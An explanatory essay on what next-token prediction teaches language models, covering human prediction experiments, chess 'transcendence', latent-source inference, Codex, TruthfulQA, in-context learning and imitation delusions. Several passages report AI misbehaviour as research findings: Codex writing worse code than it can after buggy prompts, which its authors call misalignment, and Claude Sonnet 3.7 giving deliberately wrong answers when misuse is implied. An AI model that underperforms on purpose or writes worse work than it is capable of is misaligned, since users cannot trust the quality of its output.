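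Another respondent offered an analogy with a game of rock paper scissors in which your opponent announces each move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard. But a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time, with no skill in cryptography. We can therefore infer little about a system that performs a task moderately well from how hard the task is to perform perfectly.

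Later reviews of the essay raised a related complaint. One reviewer pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument is about the training task, but his conclusion, that GPTs are predictors and not imitators, is about the trained networks. It is hard to deny that the task is prediction, but a network could get better at it by imitating in some parts and calculating in others.

Defenders read the essay as saying only that log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, because web text still contains puzzles on which better inference would lower the loss. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant a comparison with human performance, and said he was answering people who think a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. The essay refutes that argument, but it doesn't show that any actual network will surpass human ability, or how one that did would think. Some commenters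 saw no reason to expect existing architectures to get that far with realistic amounts of data.

One reply to Yudkowsky concerns where a model's useful thinking takes place. Suppose you want to know how a news story will turn out. You could have the model predict the ending directly, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and then read the conclusion. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that work for both people and the model. If the first works better, the model has knowledge that people lack or can't put into words. The same model could show both patterns on different questions, and you couldn't tell from its loss which one applied.

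The most capable current systems provide only indirect evidence on this question, because they were trained with reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as human text. One reviewer remarked in 2024 that the question of how far a model could get by predicting human text alone had already become academic. Experiments on it mostly use small or old models, but these do isolate the effect of training on human text alone.

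### People at the prediction game

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had people do the models' training task. Sixty participants worked through random passages of web text, guessing the most likely next token at each point and then seeing the right answer. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

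About five hours of practice made little difference. The seven people who practiced that long, guessing more than 500 tokens each, still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models may exist because people weren't used to how tokens split words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but this also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

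Training scores a model's whole probability distribution over the next token, not just its top guess. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word, so the second experiment estimated them indirectly. It showed 54 people a passage and two candidate tokens, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing among eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. The researchers used 1,640 such comparisons to estimate human perplexity, which measures average log loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is in effect choosing between. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model.

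This estimate is rougher than the first result. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, the eleven options limited their precision, and their perplexity was probably high partly because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Still, it is better than a previously circulated estimate, which put human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the earlier estimate had been extrapolated from people's ratings of how human sentences sounded, and rejected it.

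GPT-2 predicted text better than every participant, even though people wrote much more coherently than it did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and use any clue that helps, including clues that make no difference to coherence. The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text and writing it are different tasks. It also shows that being better at prediction implies little about general ability. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' wider general knowledge may explain some of their advantage, and that good next-token predictors may still be poor at planning.

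### Outplaying the players

A model trained by imitation can also outperform the people it imitates at what they were trying to do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define this as earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced the model's data. The reward, which training does not use, could be the quality of a chess move or the correctness of an answer.

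Their first result is negative. Suppose there are k experts, each equally likely to have produced the response to any given input x. A model that minimises log loss learns the average of their distributions:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

A response drawn from this average is in effect a response from a randomly chosen expert. The model's expected reward R is therefore the mean of the experts' rewards, and a mean can't exceed the largest value:

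R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

This changes if the program that samples from the model adjusts the probabilities first. Most such programs have a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, they draw tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one.

Suppose that every expert finds the best chess move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves at random, independently of the others. The model learns to give the best move 60% and each bad move 10%. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 60% of the time, as the experts do. A common way to apply a temperature T is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale. At temperature 0.5, the best move then gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. At temperature 0, the model plays it every time. Lowering the temperature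 has an effect like taking a vote among the experts, because most of them choose the best move and their errors are spread over the other four. The same improvement would occur with a single expert whose errors were random.

The vote fails if the experts make the same errors. Suppose they all play the right move in 60% of positions and the same bad move in the other 40%. The majority move is then right only 60% of the time, so the model does no better than a single expert. A trap that catches most players is worse, because lowering the temperature makes the model play the bad move more often.

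| How the experts err | Best move at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, over four bad moves | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| All in the same way, in 40% of positions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In a position where 70% fall for one trap and 30% see it | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Falsehoods that many people believe are errors of the shared kind, so taking the likeliest answer would not remove them.

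Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with three 50-million-parameter transformers trained on human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They were trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

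At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third also reached about 1500, but this was no better than the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In line with this, the moves in the data varied less as the rating limit rose, although they could measure this only in common positions.

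Their analysis of single moves is consistent with errors cancelling out. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that the model finds solutions a human expert couldn't.

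This is a different route past human ability from the one Yudkowsky describes. In his examples, the text is so hard to predict that a network would need superhuman skill to lower its loss. The chess models learned what weak players do, which took no such skill, and a later change to how moves were sampled removed many of the players' mistakes.

### Authors who know different things

The proof that temperature 1 can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about every subject. Real authors write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. In either field, a model that matches the text is right with probability

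0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

On a test drawn equally from both fields, each expert would score 60% and the model would score 84%, with no change in temperature. The bound on imitation still holds, because the text the two experts wrote is also 84% accurate.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and the cancelling of errors "skill denoising". They tested both by inventing a large network of facts about fictional entities, generating text from simulated experts with partial knowledge, and training GPT-2 on it. In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered close to 20% of questions correctly when it sampled at temperature 1, and over 80% when it always took the most likely token, since the right answer then needed only more support than any single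 wrong one, even if that fell short of a majority.

To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had experts write more often about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

Combining facts known to different experts was harder. For example, to name the capital of a person's birth country, a model might need to combine one expert's knowledge of the birth country with another's knowledge of its capital. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on the individual facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that crossed between experts, the model scored 34%, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. It scored over 60% when it could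 write out the intermediate step first, which split the question into two that individual experts could answer.

In the last result, the model did far better when it wrote the step down, so in this case much of its useful thinking happened through its predictions rather than before them. The experiments used artificial facts and small models, and they didn't test whether a model can discover a skill that is absent from its data.

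### Ability without an aim

If a network learned to factor enormous numbers because a few web pages list their factors, it would have a superhuman ability, but training would have rewarded it only for putting the right probability on the next digit. Log loss is the same for a network that has goals involving primes and one that simply computes them, as long as their predictions match. The difficulty of a task belongs to the training objective and doesn't by itself give the network any goals.

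When text is hard to predict, it can be useful for a network to represent the author's aim. Working out which rhyme a poet is heading for, for example, may help it predict the poem. But that aim belongs to the poet, and the next document will have a different author with a different aim. As janus points out, human text records people pursuing incompatible goals, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are better described as reporting a fact than as pursuing a goal. Prediction orthogonality implies that a better predictor can portray all these people more accurately without adopting any of their goals. It doesn't rule out that training also gives the network an aim of its own, which would be more dangerous in a very capable network. Whether that aim could be accurate prediction itself is a separate question, which depends partly on what happens when a model's output becomes its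 input.

The chess models show that a model's ability can improve without a change in its aim. Turning down the temperature made them play much better without changing any parameters, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger desire to win inside the network. "Trying to win" is still a fair summary of how they play at low temperature, but it should be more predictive to say that they play the move the players in their training data would most often choose, because this also implies that they will fall into any trap that catches most of those players.

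## How the context changes what the model appears to pursue

In the Canberra example, the best predictor gives Sydney 30% because the text doesn't show whether the author is one of those who get the capital wrong. If the page has already placed the Great Barrier Reef off Perth, its author probably knows little about Australian geography, so the best predictor gives Sydney a higher probability. The prediction changes because the page gives more evidence about the author, while the training objective stays the same.

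### A sum over possible sources

Call the context x, a possible continuation y, and the latent source z. The latent source is the unobserved author, character or process that the text so far gives evidence about. The probability of the continuation is then a sum over all the possible sources:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | x, z) is the probability that source z would continue this context with y. P(z | x) is the probability that z is the source, given the context. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x) is proportional to P(x | z) · P(z), where P(x | z) is the probability that z would produce this context and P(z) is z's share of the training distribution. The 24% for "slept" in the film reviews came from a sum of this kind over two sources, sincere and sarcastic reviewers.

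Suppose that careful programmers wrote 90% of the code files in the training data and put a bug in 2% of their lines, while careless programmers wrote the other 10% and put a bug in 30%. Suppose also that each programmer's bugs occur independently of one another. Before the first line, the chance of a bug is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048

If the first line has a bug, the probability that its author is careless rises from 10% to 0.030/0.048, or 62.5%. The chance of a bug in the next line becomes

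0.375 × 0.02 + 0.625 × 0.30 = 0.195

| Lines in the context | Probability that the programmer is careless | Chance of a bug in the next line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.8% |
| One buggy line | 62.5% | 19.5% |
| Two buggy lines | 96.2% | 28.9% |
| Ten clean lines | 0.4% | 2.1% |

A careless programmer is fifteen times as likely as a careful one to write a buggy line, so a single bug moves the prediction a long way. A clean line favours the careful programmer by only 1.4 to one, and it takes about eight of them to cancel one bug. However many bugs the context contains, the prediction never goes above 30%, because no source in the data does worse than that. (The bugs count as evidence in the same way if the model wrote them itself.)

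Someone who used a language model on two projects, one written carefully and the other carelessly, might conclude that it tries to write good code in the first and doesn't care in the second. The model's parameters would be the same in both. Training rewarded it for predicting both careful and careless programmers, and the context determines how much weight each gets. One training objective can therefore produce a different effective goal for each source that a context can indicate.

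The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over text, however the sources are divided, so a low loss can't show that a network contains a separate variable for the author. Kong and colleagues, whose theory also gives every document a hidden context, note that different pairs of their two hidden functions can give the same probabilities. The formula becomes testable when someone proposes particular sources. With the two kinds of programmer, it implies that bugs in the context should lead to more bugs, and that the same model should write better code after a better prompt.

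### Buggy code after buggy code

OpenAI tested both implications on Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex prompts whose example code contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. Code with such bugs often runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after good examples, and the gap was wider for larger models.

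Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than after good ones. This fits the programmer example, where the chance of a bug is 4.8% with no evidence and 2.1% after ten clean lines. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. This may be because both good and bad code follow requests for correct code, so the request is weak evidence of which will come next.

Chen and colleagues described this behaviour as misalignment. They call a model misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A. Codex met the first condition, since it wrote better code after good prompts. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They were unsure whether such a model has intentions, but thought it was better described as trying to continue the prompt than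 as trying to help. A model that does this would follow insecure or confused code with more of the same.

Another possible explanation is that buggy examples are strange inputs that confuse the model, in which case it couldn't have done better in that context. Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. Comparing the bugs in the examples with those in the model's code would be more convincing, since an imitator should tend to repeat the kind of mistake it has seen, while a confused model could make any kind.

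*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses tasks that language models do worse on as they grow, reports that larger Codex models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy prompts. They improved more after clean prompts, so the gap between clean and buggy prompts widened. On the latent-source account, a larger model is better both at programming and at inferring what kind of programmer wrote the code it is continuing.

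A more dramatic result supports this account less than it seems to. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four open models on half-written functions. Depending on the model, they solved 41% to 55% of the problems at the first attempt when the existing half was sound, and 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. But the bug was in the function the model had to finish, so a completion that suited the sound version would now fail. The researchers read the best model's outputs and found that it often wrote the same completion for both versions. If it had inferred a careless author, its completions would have changed, so these look more like failures to detect the bug.

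Limited ability also accounts for many bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes research in which weaker models such as CodeGen most often misinterpreted the request, while Codex most often missed a corner case. It also reports that researchers attributed some features of Codex's errors to buggy programs in the training data.

All these models are now obsolete. Developers have since trained coding assistants on whether their code works, which should make them depend less on the quality of the code they are shown.

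### Common falsehoods and the size of the model

The larger models score lower on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, partly because of how Lin and colleagues treat evasive answers. They count an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

TruthfulQA asked most of its questions after a default prompt of unrelated trivia questions and answers. It also tested the largest GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt, which attributes the answers to a Professor Smith who has thought carefully, and a "harmful" prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions.

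| GPT-3 model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Much of the smallest model's score came from answers that were true but uninformative. These made up about 23% of its answers, compared with 2% for the largest model, which gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The larger models did worse because they gave definite answers more often, not because they had lost knowledge that the smaller ones had. On questions chosen for their popular wrong answers, a definite answer usually repeated the wrong one.

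The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers. Most of the gain came from non-committal replies, since the share that was both true and informative rose by only three points. The prompt changed what the model appeared to pursue, from answering a quiz to avoiding mistakes, but it drew out little extra knowledge. The harmful prompt gives clearer evidence that context affects truthfulness, because the model was as informative as before while the share of true and informative answers fell from 18.2% to 10.9%.

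In later models, truthfulness stopped falling with size. Lin and colleagues added results for several newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and a model from Anthropic. The largest of these did better than the middle-sized ones on the multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic had used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always present. Its prompt encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this step, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, just as GPT-3 had. This suggests that the earlier decline had more to do with which source the models were continuing than with any limit on what large models could learn.

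By January 2025, the highest scorers on TruthfulQA were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). However, the multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, Evans and his co-authors released a version with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%. *Judging by the cover* found that six surface features of the answers, such as their length and how much they hedge, are enough to score 68.9% on that version. This flaw doesn't affect the GPT-3 figures in the table, which come from written answers that people judged.

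Context can still make a modern assistant less accurate. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse the answers. This looks more like the behaviour of the Assistant persona that post-training creates than an imitation of a misinformed author in the training data.

### Inferring an author's beliefs and goals

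Authors differ in what they believe, why they are writing and how careful they are. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models sometimes infer these things when predicting text, by forming a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote the context, or of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that this representation then affects what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what they write.

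Andreas takes his terms from a standard model of agency. A belief is a view about the state of the world, a desire is a ranking of possible futures, and an intention is a plan to bring about a preferred future, for example by telling somebody something. He imagines that people with various beliefs and desires form intentions and write the training corpus accordingly. The model is trained only on the writing. To continue an argument that rutabagas are sentient, it has to predict what else a person who thinks so would believe, even though very few authors think so.

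Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in a set A, a third believe those in a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten propositions by one author. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written them. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author and 36% only with an author who believes everything. The network reproduced the three kinds of author in roughly the right proportions, although the encyclopaedia as a whole contradicts itself.

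From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a linear classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time. This may be as well as anything could do. Suppose that A and B are equally large and have nothing in common, and that each token is one proposition. An author who believes everything will then start one article in sixteen with five propositions from the same set, and nobody could tell such an article from the work of an A or B author. The best possible accuracy is

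2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 15/16 ≈ 0.979

When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average of its states on A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

He then surveys experiments on more realistic text. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Li and colleagues studied models reading text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. The researchers could read the objects' states from the models' internal representations with up to 97% accuracy. After they edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

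These experiments support both of Andreas's claims for narrow variables, such as a reviewer's attitude or the contents of a beaker. His evidence about desires is weaker because it consists of the TruthfulQA prompts, where nobody looked inside the model and most of the improvement came from non-committal answers. Andreas also stresses that models fail at this kind of inference. He quotes a GPT-3 model's continuation of a sentence whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model wrote that the mother always made it for the narrator as a child.

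If Andreas is right, asking what a base model believes may be a mistake. Beliefs would belong to the characters the model simulates, which janus calls simulacra, rather than to the model itself.

Models can also reproduce differences between real groups of people. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used participants' answers to large American surveys to write first-person backstories for GPT-3, with details such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. Given a backstory, GPT-3 gave a higher probability to the participant's chosen presidential candidate than to the other main candidate in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, though its training data ended in 2019.

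This is good evidence that one network can imitate many different sources, but the task was often easy. The backstories stated the person's party, and for strong partisans the agreement was 97%. For people with no leaning towards either party, agreement was 53% in 2020, barely better than chance.

Argyle and colleagues also use the latent-source formula to correct for who writes on the internet. GPT-3's overall forecast of a vote V is the sum of P(V | B) · P(B) over backstories B. The people whose writing GPT-3 learned from aren't typical of voters, so the researchers take the backstories from a representative survey, which replaces the internet's P(B) with the population's. The correction works only to the extent that GPT-3 gets P(V | B) right for each group.

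A latent source may need to include more than an author's beliefs and background. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable model is unlikely to simulate only an individual author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate environment in some detail and more distant matters only roughly.

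Prompts are hard to control because the source a prompt leads a model to imitate depends on what else the model has learned. Hubinger, who comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, imagines a prompt saying that he has moved away from it. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that knows he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

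### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A context can also indicate a task. If a prompt lists five English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English word, a large base model will usually write the sixth word's French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the latent-source formula to explain why next-token prediction would produce the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In their theory, every training document has a latent concept, such as a topic or a format, and a hidden Markov model that depends on this concept generates the text. To predict long documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far.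 It can do the same with a prompt made of examples, since all the examples share a concept.

But such prompts don't look much like training documents, because ordinary text rarely jumps from one short example to another. The model may treat each jump as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the right concept if each example, on average, provides more evidence for it over every rival than the jumps can take away. As the number of examples grows, the model's best guess then becomes as accurate as that of a predictor given the concept from the start.

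In a test of the theory, small transformers and recurrent networks were trained on artificial documents generated from several concepts. Both learned in context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. When all the training documents came from a single concept, the ability disappeared. The theory implies this, because training on one concept doesn't teach a network to work out which concept a document came from.

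Real models at first seemed to fit the idea that the examples in a prompt mainly indicate which familiar task to perform. If that is right, wrong labels should do limited harm, because the inputs and the format still indicate the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell.

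Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, consistently reversed the labels in the prompt, so that favourable reviews counted as negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning, while the largest ones followed the reversed labels. A possible Bayesian explanation is that larger models give more weight to the evidence in the prompt. But such an explanation can fit almost any result if nobody has measured the prior beforehand.

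Coin flips allow a stricter test, because the right answer can be calculated. Someone who starts by considering every bias equally likely and then sees eight heads in ten flips should give heads a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, on the next flip. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often began with a poor prior but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

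Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had been less favourable in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian can't expect in advance that the next one will move the prediction in a particular direction. In the programmer example, the first line has a 4.8% chance of raising the prediction to 19.5% and a 95.2% chance of lowering it to 4.06%. The average is

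0.048 × 0.195 + 0.952 × 0.0406 ≈ 0.048

which is the prediction before the line was written. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this condition in a number of settings, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Models may have more difficulty when they have to infer a person's preferences over several rounds. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user, who revealed the preferred flight after each round. A good assistant would gradually work out how much the user cares about price, stops and so on. The models improved little after the first round and did much worse than a Bayesian program. Fine-tuning them on that program's recommendations helped, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of choice. The models could therefore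 learn to update their estimates of a user's preferences, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to do so reliably.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, the 2026 paper on hidden Markov models, also reports representations inside the networks whose geometry matches the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states. This supports the idea that models infer something like a latent source, though a network can represent the right probabilities and still use them poorly.

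Bayes' rule describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, which real networks only approximate. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a context's effect on a model than to its size. Even if the shares of careful and careless programmers were exactly right, a real model's bug rate probably wouldn't go from 4.8% to 19.5% after one buggy line.

### Labels in the training text

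A developer can specify the quality of the model's source instead of leaving the model to infer it. Chen and colleagues suggested labelling Codex's training data by quality and then putting the "high quality" label in the prompt when people use the model. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues had already built CTRL, a model trained on text that began with codes for source or style.

In the programmer example, a label would keep the chance of another bug low after one buggy line but have less effect after two. Suppose an automatic checker gives the label to 95% of the files by careful programmers and 5% of those by careless ones. A labelled file then has a 0.6% chance of being by a careless programmer and a 2.2% chance of a bug in its first line. After one buggy line, the chance of a bug in the next is 4.3%, compared with 19.5% in an unlabelled file. After two buggy lines, the chances are 17.9% and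 28.9%.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored pieces of training text for toxicity, personal information or, for code, violations of a style guide. They marked each piece as good or bad based on its score, and the model learned to predict the text given the marker. Starting generation with the "good" marker reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even against prompts designed to provoke it, and the models remained about as capable on other tasks. The method also worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same scores.

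They compared this with filtering, which removes the bad text altogether, along with whatever else it could have taught the model. With labels, the model can learn from a rude but well-informed comment and still keep the rudeness out of text marked as good. The experiments used small models, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the scorers were imperfect. A model trained this way learns what the scorer rates as toxic, which may differ from what people consider toxic.

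A page's web address can also serve as a label, without anyone having to score the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address before each document for most of the training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched one trained normally, using a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made harmful output less likely, and adding the address of an invented quiz site improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

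The invented site shows that a label doesn't have to be genuine to have an effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a more worrying version of this point. Ideally, the paper says, a model could be conditioned on an article really having appeared on the New York Times website, not just on a text that claims to come from there. Addresses in the training data help, but an address is just another observation that somebody could have faked or mislabelled. If many pages in the data had false addresses, a good predictor would learn to rely on addresses less.

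Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are absent. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels for the rules that had generated each text. Training with labels helped when the prompt was long enough to reveal the source but hurt when it was too short, probably because a network that is given the source in a label gets less practice at inferring it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found a similar pattern with real text, where training on web addresses improved results only with longer prompts. Labels for quality did not clearly speed up training, while labels for topic and format helped steer what the model wrote.

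In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled harmful text, filtered and rewrote training data, and added examples of refusals. The share of attacks that got a harmful response from their model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. Because they combined these methods, the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone.

All these methods select from what the training text contains. In the programmer example, even a perfectly accurate label would leave the bug rate at 2%, because careful programmers make mistakes that often. Sampling at a low temperature might remove some of the remaining bugs, if different programmers make different ones. Otherwise, developers who want fewer bugs than their best source produces have to find better code or train the model on whether its own code works.

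## What happens when the model continues its own output

During pre-training, the context always comes from an existing document. If the model gives the document's next token a low probability, its loss goes up, but the following prediction is still based on the token that the document contains. When someone uses the model, however, each token that the program samples is added to the context, and after a few hundred tokens the context may be mostly the model's own output. Researchers call text produced this way a rollout.

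When a model continues its own output, it can encounter contexts unlike any in its training and build on its own mistakes. The model writes nothing during pre-training, so pre-training never scores the effects of what it writes. This limits which goals the training could have rewarded.

### How small errors add up

A car that learns to steer by behaviour cloning from a careful driver trains on recordings made almost entirely from the middle of the lane. If it drifts slightly to one side, its camera shows a view that is rare in those recordings, so it steers less accurately and drifts further. This is usually called compounding error.

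For example, suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step while its situation is familiar, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 for an imitator that always recovers immediately. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 368 and 1.

Mistakes are often easier to recover from in text than in driving, because people notice and correct their mistakes in writing, which gives the model examples of recovery in its training documents. A model that has just written a wrong step in a proof may then write that something must have gone wrong. But if writers who made that kind of mistake usually carried on without correcting it, a model that imitates them well will do the same, just as it writes more bugs after a buggy line.

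Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee that a good imitator writes about as well as its sources also weakens as the output gets longer. Log losses add up across tokens, so a divergence from the training distribution of 0.001 nats per token becomes 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and 1 nat over 1,000. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality then implies that the model's average differs from its sources' average by at most 0.22 for 100 tokens and at most 0.71 for 1,000, and the second limit is too loose to guarantee much.

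One remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the imitator act and has the expert say what to do in the situations that result. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out that this helps less if the imitator can already predict the expert exactly. They study a different problem, which would remain even if the imitator's predictions were exact.

### Treating a choice as evidence

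Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and what was in the box, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts well when the expert chooses. Before the choice, it gives each box a probability of 50%. After the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. When the model chooses instead, it samples box 1 with a probability of 50%, adds that choice to its context, and again predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is now 50%, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions.

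They arise because the location of the prize caused the expert's choice but not the model's. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) marks an action a that someone has set independently of its usual causes. If θ is the hidden fact and o is what the agent observes after acting, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence that the action itself provides. An agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

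The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Another of their examples has five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model initially assigns each machine the same probability of being the best, and then plays machine 3.

| How the model treats its own choice | Probability that machine 3 is best, after a loss | After a win |
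|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 8% | 43% |

If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, losing on machine 3 raises the probability it gives to that machine being the best from 20% to 33%. The loss is evidence against the machine, but the supposed expert's choice is stronger evidence for it. In one 20-round run printed by Ortega and colleagues, such a model played the same losing machine 19 times and won five times. In another it mostly played a different losing machine, and in a third it found the best one. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic above explains their results.

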